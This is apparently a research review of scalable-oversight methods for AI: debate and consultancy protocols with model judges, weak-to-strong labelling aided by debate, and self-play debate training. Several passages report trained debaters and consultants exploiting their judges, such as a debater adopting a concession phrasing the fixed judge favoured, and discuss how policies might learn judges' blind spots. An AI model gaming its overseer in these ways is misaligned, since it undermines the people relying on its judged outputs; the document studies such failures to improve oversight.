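| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 98–100% | 100% |
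| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate helped a lot on three pairings and had no measurable effect on two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain on the first pairing was 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable estimate. Their overall range is therefore 7 to 16 points.

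Most of the improvement comes from rejecting wrong solutions. On the three pairings that benefited, the share of all questions on which the judge accepted a wrong solution fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the share on which it rejected a right one changed by less than three. The drop is larger as a share of wrong solutions alone. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after a consultancy and about 33% after a debate.

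On the three pairings that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when the rebuttals were removed and it read only the solution and the critic's first assessment. The short version is also cheaper, at roughly 2 cents per problem instead of 6 for the larger Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to labelling without training, because rebuttals may have a value under optimization that their experiment can't detect.

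### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between pairings with a two-part condition. The first part is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. You can measure this by comparing the accuracy of the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with that of a judge that sees only the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge on the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better on the smaller Qwen pairing, so neither critic had anything useful to pass on. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them doesn't explain the split, because this was true of all five debaters, including the two that didn't help.

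Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. One programming problem asked for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program accepted totals too small to be possible. A judge without a critic retraced the sample inputs, which all worked, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic gave the correct minimum, which for three nodes is five. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of three, saw that no such tree exists, and rejected the program.

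The gpt-oss judge failed at the same job. On another problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to exactly this input. The judge wrote out a table that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case and printing 1, then accepted the program with 99% confidence. This resembles the logic puzzles of Kenton and colleagues, where the losing debater had often found the flaw and the judge missed it.

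The second part of the condition has weaker support than the first. Both parts hold on three pairings and both fail on the other two, so we can't tell from these five pairings which part matters or whether both follow from general ability. The checking rates come from Claude Opus, which rated transcripts using a questionnaire, and no one has compared its ratings with a person's.

In the companion post, Elasky and colleagues report evidence on the other side. They split the judge's verdicts by whether the critic was right. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of right solutions that it accepts) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop is a selection effect, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But the authors conclude that the judge probably defers to the critic, despite instructions to check for itself. On the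 three successful pairings, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's.

If that's right, the judge's accuracy after a debate is mostly the critic's accuracy. This would explain why, in the first pairing, replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, the gain fell to 1.9, which isn't statistically significant. Debate's score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, while consultancy's rose from 0.69 to 0.82 because the new judge was nearly as good as the critic. Debate's value for training would then depend on whether the critic stays accurate as the proposer's solutions change.

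### The choice of score and baseline

A commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Consultancy makes judges agree with the proposer more often, and macro-F1 penalizes lopsided verdicts even when they contain no less information. Suppose half of the solutions are right. A judge that accepts solutions at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 if it accepts half of them and 0.40 if it accepts 90%, although its verdicts are uninformative in both cases.

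Elasky and colleagues agreed that this was a problem with the preprint and calculated its size. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted 79% of programs after a debate and 86% after a consultancy. Accepting programs at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the problem accounts for about one of the fourteen points. Plain accuracy also rose on all three successful pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

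They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and is zero for any judge that guesses. Debate still won wherever it had won before. J is more useful than macro-F1 for predicting training because, in the GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, it determines whether wrong answers become rarer. The published error counts give the larger Qwen pair a J of about 0.34 after a consultancy and 0.62 after a debate. In that model, both protocols would push the policy in the right direction, and debate would do so about one and a half times as fast at the start. This prediction assumes that the judge's errors fall evenly on all wrong programs.

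The rewritten post adds competition mathematics, which the authors had avoided in the preprint. In pilot debates, they had found solutions that reached the right final number without proving a key step, so a judge could be right about the answer but wrong about the reasoning. With mathematics included, debate beats consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and pairing. One of the five involves gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code.

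The mathematics results look weaker against the simplest form of RLAIF, in which the judge sees the solution but no argument for it.

| Mathematics: debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. Against the solution-only baseline, debate's 15-point lead with the larger Qwen pair shrinks to 5 points, its lead with gpt-oss disappears, and it falls behind with the smaller Qwen pair. On code and puzzles, the three successful pairings keep their gains against this baseline.

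The answer key can change the ranking too. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the false positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They traced the difference to faulty tasks. In one, both the start and end dates count according to the description, which makes ten days, but the test accepts only nine. Judges accepted sensible programs that failed the tests. An automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks.

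### Rankings with people and with cooperating models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two claims about a little-known scientific or technological topic they believed, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

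Language models gained less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate with human judges and as a reason to worry about fully automated training, in which a model judge supplies the reward.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that outperformed debate. Two consultants start with different answers to an expert-level question, exactly one of which is right. In each round they look for the crux of their disagreement, and either may switch to the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with debate, where the consultants have to hold their positions. Guessing between the two answers at random would score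 50%.

The judging ranking seems especially unlikely to carry over to training here. In the analysis by Jiang and colleagues, the gain comes from consultants who converge on the truth, and the judge accepts almost any answer both endorse. They assume the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say a dishonest model would be a problem for either protocol. Two models trained on this judge's verdicts would earn nearly full reward for agreeing with each other, whether or not the answer was right.

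### What prompted transcripts leave out

Elasky and colleagues collected one solution per problem, so their scores can't separate a judge's ability to recognize right solutions from its ability to recognize easy problems. Telling the two apart would require comparing its verdicts on several solutions to the same problem. Khan and colleagues did give the judge a right and a wrong answer to each question, but the wrong answers came from the dataset, so they weren't mistakes the model would have made itself.

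The remaining errors also have a pattern that a policy might learn to exploit. On the puzzles, in 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's rule and rechecked the proposer's worked examples, without testing the rule on the grid that determined whether the answer was right. An average over 120 puzzles doesn't show whether a proposer trained against this judge would get better at solving puzzles or at presenting convincing rules.

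Critics rejected a correct program in 3% to 11% of code problems, depending on the pairing, usually after tracing it wrongly. One critic skipped a line, got −1 instead of 3, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. A judge that isn't running the program can easily believe such a trace. None of these critics had been trained on the judge's verdicts, and a critic rewarded for such objections would probably raise more of them.

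The commenter who objected to macro-F1 also thought that a critic free to agree with the proposer was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their protocol isn't adversarial, and they want to train with both kinds of critic. They also caution that better labels don't guarantee that a policy trained on them will improve or stay robust.

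## Debate transcripts as help for a weak labeller of a stronger model

Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of a weak judge's labels but didn't train a model on them. The easiest next step is to have the weak model label a batch of examples once, train a stronger model on them, and grade the stronger model against the correct answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) developed this method at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model standing in for people and a large one for a future system that people can't fully evaluate. They named it after their main finding, that the strong model usually ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from.

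### How the experiment works

The weak labeller plays the judge's part, and the strong model, or student, is the policy. The experimenter needs questions with known answers and trains three models:

1. A small model learns from the true labels on half of the data and then labels the other half. Its accuracy on test questions is the weak performance.
2. A large model, the student, learns from the small model's labels.
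3. A second copy of the large model learns from true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three accuracies:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

For example, on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, one experiment had a weak performance of 90.0%, a student at 92.6% and a ceiling of 93.4%. The PGR is (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0) = 2.6 / 3.4, or 76.5%. A PGR of zero means that the student is no better than the small model, and 100% means that it did as well as it would have with perfect labels. (Google DeepMind's debate-training experiments use the same kind of ratio for reinforcement learning runs.)

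The student can beat its labeller because a large pretrained model has often already learned the task, and the labels only have to elicit that ability. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

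### Debate for a 7-billion-parameter labeller

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debate to improve the labels. The task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Two copies of Qwen-14B, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, took randomly assigned opposite sides and debated for three turns. In one SciQ item, the question was what people use to lift heavy loads such as scrap iron, and the proposed answer was electromagnets. The first debater explained how a current produces the magnetic field. The second claimed that electromagnets can hold metal but are too weak to lift it. The first replied, with little further argument, that people do use them for lifting.

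Next, Lang and colleagues appended the transcripts to the items and trained four labellers, all copies of the smaller Qwen-7B, on the result with the true labels. Each labeller trained on a different set of debates about the same items. The researchers averaged the four labellers' predicted probabilities to label the other half of the data, then trained a Qwen-14B student on these labels.

They compared debate with three alternatives. In plain finetuning, the labeller gets no help. In consultancy, one copy of Qwen-14B argues for a randomly chosen side. In market-making, which Hubinger proposed in 2020, one copy argues against the unaided labeller's answer. The table lists the student's accuracy in each case, with the PGR in brackets to the nearest whole percent. BoolQ and CosmosQA test reading comprehension, and AnthropicHH records people's preferences between chatbot replies.

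| Help for the labeller | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain finetuning) | 91.5 (44) | 88.0 (51) | 88.2 (30) | 49.5 (35) |
| Consultancy | 91.5 (44) | 87.8 (46) | 88.3 (35) | 49.3 (25) |
| Market-making | 91.6 (47) | 87.6 (41) | 88.2 (30) | 49.5 (35) |
| Debate, one labeller | 91.7 (50) | 88.2 (56) | 88.4 (39) | 49.5 (35) |
| Debate, four labellers, same debates | 91.8 (53) | 88.3 (59) | 88.4 (39) | 49.7 (45) |
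| Debate, four labellers, different debates | 92.6 (76) | 88.7 (69) | 88.8 (57) | 50.2 (70) |
| *Unaided labeller itself* | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| *Ceiling* | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The full method came first on all four datasets, with a PGR of 57% to 76% against 30% to 51% for plain finetuning.

### How much of the gain comes from debate

The full method beats plain finetuning by 1.1 accuracy points on SciQ and by 0.6 or 0.7 points on the other datasets. These gains look large in PGR because it divides them by a small gap. On SciQ the gap is 3.4 points, so each point of accuracy adds 29 points of PGR. Lang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The consistent order across datasets is some evidence that the gain is real, but a difference of 0.2 points would be four answers in a test set of 2,000.

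The AnthropicHH result is almost uninformative. The task has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. The strong model trained on true labels, which sets the ceiling, scores 50.8%, and the unaided labeller scores 48.8%. If the two classes are balanced, as Lang and colleagues intended, reversing all the labeller's answers would score 51.2%, above the ceiling. The PGR of 70% on this dataset is therefore 70% of a two-point gap around chance.

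Most of the remaining gain depends on having four labellers that each read different debates. With one labeller, debate beats plain finetuning by 0.2 points on each of SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, and ties on AnthropicHH. Four labellers that read the same debates add at most 0.2 points over a single labeller, while four that each read different debates add 0.4 to 0.9.

The paper doesn't settle whether averaging labels over four different consultancies would have worked as well as debate. Each consultant argues a random side, so seven times out of eight the four would cover both sides between them, and the averaged label would draw on arguments for each, as it does in a debate. The paper uses an ensemble of four "unless stated otherwise", but it describes ensembles only for debate and never states whether the consultancy and market-making results used them. If they used a single labeller, the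 fair comparison is with single-labeller debate, which leads consultancy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The consultant also got one turn, while the debaters got three between them, and Lang and colleagues themselves call consultancy a fairly weak baseline.

The larger problem for comparing judging accuracy with training value is that the paper reports the student's accuracy but not the labellers' accuracy after debate, consultancy or market-making. The "weak" figure in every PGR is the accuracy of the unaided labeller, so the PGR combines the improvement in the labels with the student's improvement on those labels. On SciQ, the published numbers are consistent with the four labellers already being 92.6% accurate with debates, in which case the student added nothing, or with their being 90.5% accurate, in which case debate hardly improved the labels but the student learned more from them.

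### A study that scored both labeller and student

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did report both accuracies, on SciQ. The labeller was Qwen-1.8B-chat, which was prompted to label the items but not trained on the task. Qwen-7B provided the help and was also the student. In one version two copies of it debated, and in another a single copy wrote background knowledge about the question without taking a side.

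| Help for the labeller | Labeller accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

The six conditions rank in the same order in both columns, apart from one tie. Labelling accuracy predicted the value of the labels here, though the student's accuracy varied by only 3.2 points while the labeller's varied by 12.6.

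Debate came last on both measures. In one example, "hydrogen" was the proposed answer to the question of what organic chemistry is the chemistry of. The labeller rejected it when shown only the question and answer, but accepted it after reading arguments from both sides. Sang and colleagues blame debaters that follow instructions poorly and a labeller too small to handle long, conflicting text. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with objective answers. The last explanation seems unlikely, since Lang and colleagues got their largest gain on the same dataset. Their labeller was about four times as large as Sang and colleagues' and was trained on transcripts with the true labels, while the smaller one was only prompted. Debate also didn't help Gemma 7B, the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested.

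Labeller accuracy and student accuracy ranked the methods differently in another of Sang and colleagues' experiments, which had no debate and combined several versions of GPT-2 into one labeller. Combining predictions from different layers of the network gave a labeller accuracy of 71.9%, and combining models trained on different random samples gave 71.4%. But the labels from the random-sample method produced better students, with 72.7% accuracy against 72.1% for one student size and 73.8% against 73.1% for a larger one. A third technique, AdaBoost, which trains each new labeller mainly on the examples that the previous one got wrong, raised the labeller's accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered all three students' accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 points. These differences are small, a dozen or so answers in 2,000, and could be chance. At most they suggest that labelling accuracy is a usable guide to student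 accuracy when protocols differ by seven points, but a poor one when they differ by half a point.

### Labels of equal accuracy can teach differently

Burns and colleagues tested this by creating several sets of labels with the same error rate. They flipped some of the true labels, either at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, or according to how confident the strong model was. The PGR varied widely between these sets. A student can't predict random errors, so with enough data it learns the underlying pattern and ends up much more accurate than its labels. But it quickly learns errors that follow a simple rule, such as "wrong on long questions".

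In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question that revealed the weak model's label, which made copying the labeller trivial. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the effect an exact form for a simple kind of student, one that fits a linear model to a fixed set of features by least squares. Split the labeller's error into a part that the student can represent, e₁, and a part that it can't, e₂. Then

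$$\text{labeller's error} = \|e_1\|^2 + \|e_2\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_1\|^2$$

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out e₂ and inherits all of e₁. Suppose one labeller has a total error of 5, of which the student can represent 1, and another has a total error of 2, all of which the student can represent. The second labeller is more accurate, but its student's error is A + 2 instead of A + 1.

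In Li and Cai's simulations on artificial data, the rank correlation between a labeller's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had structure. They leave open how often the correlation weakens like this in practice. They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which labeller is best for a student. A modest number of true labels can, and in their linear setting that number depends on how many labellers are being compared, not on the size of the student's feature set.

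The closest evidence from real language models concerns how similar the labeller and the student are. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students for 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks each. They measured how much more often the two models in each pair gave the same answers than their accuracies would produce by chance. The more similar the models were, the less the student gained (r = −0.85). Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, but it remained significant. Students also picked up knowledge they had lacked, correctly answering 42% of the questions that the labeller got right and a strong model trained on true labels got wrong.

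Debate may have a drawback as a labelling aid, at least when the debaters are copies of the student model, as they were for both Lang and Sang. The labeller then relies partly on the student's own judgments. Its labels may become more accurate but also share more of the student's mistakes, and so teach the student less than their accuracy suggests. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and Goel and colleagues caution that their result is a correlation.

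The labeller's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, may also matter. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on both the labeller's calibration and its accuracy. Lang and colleagues trained the student on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, so averaging four labellers could have helped by giving it better-calibrated targets, even if few labels switched between yes and no.

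### Weak critics instead of weak labellers

A weak model can also supervise a stronger one without judging it. In Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the strong model answers a question, the weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it. They first tested this without training, using the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 as the strong model and Phi-4-mini as the critic. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one of 16 attempts was right, for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

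| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Weak critic, one critique per answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One critique reused, best | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One critique reused, random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One critique reused, worst | 83.3% | 88.0% |

Here "best" means a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and "worst" means one that had done the opposite. Better critiques led to better results on both tasks. On IFEval, though, scores rose ten points even with the worst critiques, so much of the improvement may come from making a second attempt. Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique. Their measure is also generous, since it counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With a single attempt, the critic improved GPQA Diamond by only 1.5 points, from 50.5% to 52.0%.

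They then trained the strong model to answer without the critique as it would have answered with it. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 other GPQA questions, a smaller strong model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round of training.

Jin and colleagues found that critiques that helped before training also helped the model improve during it, which fits the idea that a protocol's usefulness before training predicts its value as a training signal. The experiment is weak evidence, because the training kept only critiques that led to a correct revised answer, and checking this required the true answers. The critic was therefore never the only source of supervision. They also trained with only one protocol, so they could not check whether protocols rank the same way in training as they do before it.

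### Fixed labels put little pressure on the judge

In the experiments by Lang and Sang, the judge labels each item in a dataset once. The judge never scores the student's answers, and nobody trains or selects the debaters to win. A rare mistake that the judge finds persuasive therefore makes a few labels wrong but does not become more common.

The student can still overtrain. When the student was much larger than its labeller, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise and then fall within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the labeller's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with the end of training, but finding that peak requires true labels.

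This decline has a floor that reinforcement learning lacks, because a student that copies its labeller perfectly is exactly as accurate as the labeller. In that limit, ranking protocols by labelling accuracy and by student accuracy gives the same order. The two rankings can differ only because students stop short of perfect copying, and how much they differ depends on the kinds of errors in the labels. In the worked example, by contrast, protocol X judged more accurately than Y at the start but trained a much worse policy under heavy optimization. An experiment with fixed labels can't produce that kind of reversal, so even perfect agreement between the two rankings in such an experiment would be little evidence that they agree in reinforcement learning.

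Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, and they listed as an open problem whether a reward model with a high PGR would hold up when a policy trains against it. Their students also recovered least on predicting people's preferences between replies, which is the task a reward model performs in RLHF.

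## Debaters trained by self-play and scored by judge accuracy

The labelling experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. In 2023 and 2024, two groups, one at Anthropic and one at New York University (NYU), trained debaters to win by rewarding a model whenever the judge took its side. Both groups then measured how often the judge reached the right verdict when two copies of the trained model debated. This is still judging accuracy, but measured after the debaters have had a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

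### Anthropic's attempt in 2023

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes using reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 to debate. The questions came from QuALITY, each with two possible answers, and the judge could not see the story. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each debater write a single argument that addressed the objections it expected, without seeing the other debater's argument. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program checked the debaters' quotes against the story.

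The judge, also a version of Claude 2, gave each answer a score. A debater's reward was the score of its own answer minus the score of the other answer. The same model wrote both arguments, a setup called self-play.

While the judge stayed fixed, the debater learned to defend wrong answers by conceding that the right one might look correct at first glance, then claiming that a closer look supported its own. The judge favoured this phrasing, so the debater used it constantly. This is an early case of judge hacking. Radhakrishnan got rid of it by training the judge alongside the debater, on the true answers to the 1,586 training questions.

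The debater got better at winning. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same project, Bowman (2023) put the gain at about 100 Elo points, which means that the trained debater should beat the untrained one about 64% of the time. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%.

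Those accuracy figures compare judges at different stages of training, averaged over debaters of all strengths. When Radhakrishnan held the judge fixed and compared weaker debaters with stronger ones, accuracy showed no strong trend. The improvement therefore seems to come from training the judge on true answers rather than from better debating. Bowman was more optimistic, because the system as a whole found the truth more often even as dishonest debaters became more effective. But a developer who needs debate has no true answers to train the judge on for the task at hand. As a next step, Radhakrishnan proposed training a judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task.

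Radhakrishnan attributed the missing trend to the limited ability of the models of the time, and named the shortage of tasks and data as the biggest bottleneck. The published transcripts suggest another difficulty. The program that checked quotes treated a harmless copying error the same as an invented quote, so an honest debater could lose its best evidence by copying it carelessly. One question asked where a character called Dan had taken another character, Blote. The argument for the right answer, a prison, rested on a passage about the place "where they do time", but the program had marked that quote as unverified, and the judge had been told to trust only verified quotes. The argument for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, came with three verified quotes.

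### The NYU experiment

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first training run in which stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. Their debater was a version of the open model Llama 3 8B adapted to read a whole story at once. They first finetuned it on transcripts of 97 debates between people and 335 between GPT-4 models, so that it could already debate when self-play began.

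Each debate had two turns. Both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote a second speech. One debate was about why a family in a story was travelling. One debater argued that they were missionaries and quoted a character's hopes of building up a community, while the other argued that they wanted money and quoted the grandfather talking about his hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each accused the other of misreading its quote.

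The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues had to finetune because the standard version's stated confidence didn't match how often it was right, which makes for a poor reward. The standard version also agreed with a consultant 72% of the time before anyone had trained the consultant to persuade it, even though half of the assigned answers were wrong. They finetuned the judge on people's verdicts and confidence ratings from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. About one in ten of those verdicts was wrong, and they left the mistakes in, so the judge learned to imitate people's verdicts, not to match the correct answers. They then froze the judge, so it never trained on transcripts from the new debaters, which is an important difference from Anthropic's experiment.

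### Turning confidence into a reward

To learn which speeches win, the model must compare pairs of speeches written in the same situation. Arnesen and colleagues produced these pairs with branching rollouts, in which one debater is the target. In the first turn, the target writes two speeches and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the debate. In the second turn, the target writes two speeches in each version, which gives the judge four complete debates to read.

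Suppose two debates follow each of two opening speeches. The judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.8 and 0.6 in the debates that follow the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in those that follow the second. A second-turn speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the judge's confidence in that debate. An opening speech appears in two debates, so its score is the average of the two, 0.7 for the first opening and 0.4 for the second. The four debates therefore yield three pairs, one of openings and two of second-turn speeches.

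The training method was a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a type of preference training. Ordinary DPO records only which speech won. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use the size of the difference, so they converted the two scores, C₀ and C₁, into a target probability P that the first speech is better, and trained the model's own implied preference, P_θ, to match it:

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\big), \qquad P_\theta = \sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\right]\right)$$

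Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. For debate, γ was 7 and λ, which the paper calls β, was 0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy between P and P_θ, plus a small term that directly encourages the better speech. For the openings scored 0.7 and 0.4, the target is σ(2.1), or 89%. Two speeches scored 0.52 and 0.50 would get a target of 53%, so the model learns almost nothing from a difference that is probably noise. Ordinary DPO would use a target of 100% for the higher-scored speech in both pairs.

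Using the size of the difference produced stronger debaters. After one round of training, models trained on two other graded rewards, the logarithm of the confidence and its log-odds, beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively. Plain confidence narrowly beat both, so Arnesen and colleagues used it.

The loss also shows how hard this training pushes against the judge. If the model matched every target exactly, then P_θ = P, and rearranging gives

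$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0)}{\pi_\theta(y_1)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\,e^{(\gamma/\lambda)(C_0 - C_1)}$$

This is the odds formula for a KL-penalized policy, with an optimization pressure of γ/λ = 14. A speech that makes the judge ten points more confident becomes about four times as likely relative to its rival. For consultancy, γ was 10, so the pressure was 20 and the factor was about seven. In the worked example with protocols X and Y, a pressure of 14 was enough for Y to overtake X but far below the level at which X's policy collapsed. A real model won't match the targets exactly, but these rough numbers suggest moderate pressure.

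Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds. In each round, they drew 7,512 new pairs from debates on 1,252 questions, pooled them with the earlier pairs, and restarted training from the finetuned model.

### Stronger debaters and a more accurate judge

The evaluation used checkpoints from the final round and 433 questions, none of which shared a story with the training transcripts. The debater's win rate against the other checkpoints rose from 31% before self-play to 67% at the end, and the final model beat the starting one in 82.5% of their direct debates. The judge's accuracy on debates between two copies of the same model rose by four percentage points.

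A four-point gain in accuracy on 433 questions amounts to about 17 questions. Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶, which a test with one verdict per question could hardly produce, so their calculation presumably pools many debates about the same questions. It therefore doesn't measure how much the gain would vary if they trained the debaters again. They did train a separate model for debates with only one speech each, and judge accuracy also rose with debating skill in those debates.

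Training also made consultants more convincing. The judge sided with the starting consultant 36% of the time and with the final one 50% of the time, but its accuracy didn't change. Half of the consultants defend the right answer, so the judge must have become more willing to accept right and wrong answers by about the same amount. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but that judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. With a calibrated judge, the downward trend for consultancy disappeared, but the upward trend for debate remained.

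Arnesen and colleagues also strengthened the consultancy baseline. In single consultancy, the ordinary form, the consultant argues for an assigned answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses the case for each answer separately and the experimenter averages the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's speech. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all checkpoints. "Easy" questions are the 66% on which the debater, before self-play, picked the right answer when asked which one to defend.

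| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Seven of the nine points of judge accuracy separating debate from single consultancy come from showing the judge the case for both answers. The other two come almost entirely from hard questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on easy ones. Debaters also improved the judge's accuracy on hard questions as they trained, which is mildly encouraging because people want oversight protocols mainly for hard questions.

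### What the models learned

The final debate model quoted 96% more words in its speeches than the starting model did. The consultant quoted 70% less, although that trend was noisy and barely significant. It also became repetitive. In the final consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first speech, even though its instructions asked for new material.

Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, without finetuning, judge the same models. Across checkpoints, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They suggest that debaters learned arguments that work on judges in general, whereas consultants learned whatever persuaded the judge they trained against. Comparing judges this way is a useful check for judge hacking because it doesn't require knowing the true answers. The result isn't conclusive here,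 because the consultants' win rates covered a much narrower range than the debaters', which tends to lower a correlation, and two models from the same company may share weaknesses that this comparison would miss.

Refutation, which the theory behind debate relies on, played little part in these results. Judges were as accurate after one speech each, with no chance for replies, as after two. The reward during training is what helped. In the one-speech format, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and the starting models did equally well. But in the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. A debater's reward depends on how its speech compares with an opposing one, so an unsupported assertion earns less when the rival speech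 has evidence.

The quotes may also explain why this experiment succeeded where Anthropic's had not. Radhakrishnan noted that the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training in Anthropic's experiment, and the judge's accuracy didn't depend on the debater's strength. In the NYU experiment, the quoted text nearly doubled and accuracy rose. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the judge, the reward and the starting model. It fits Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did better with the quotes alone than with quotes and arguments.

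If the guess is right, the gain has a limit. Bowman pointed out that debaters on QuALITY who argue for long enough will eventually quote the whole story, and the judge can then read it and ignore the arguments.

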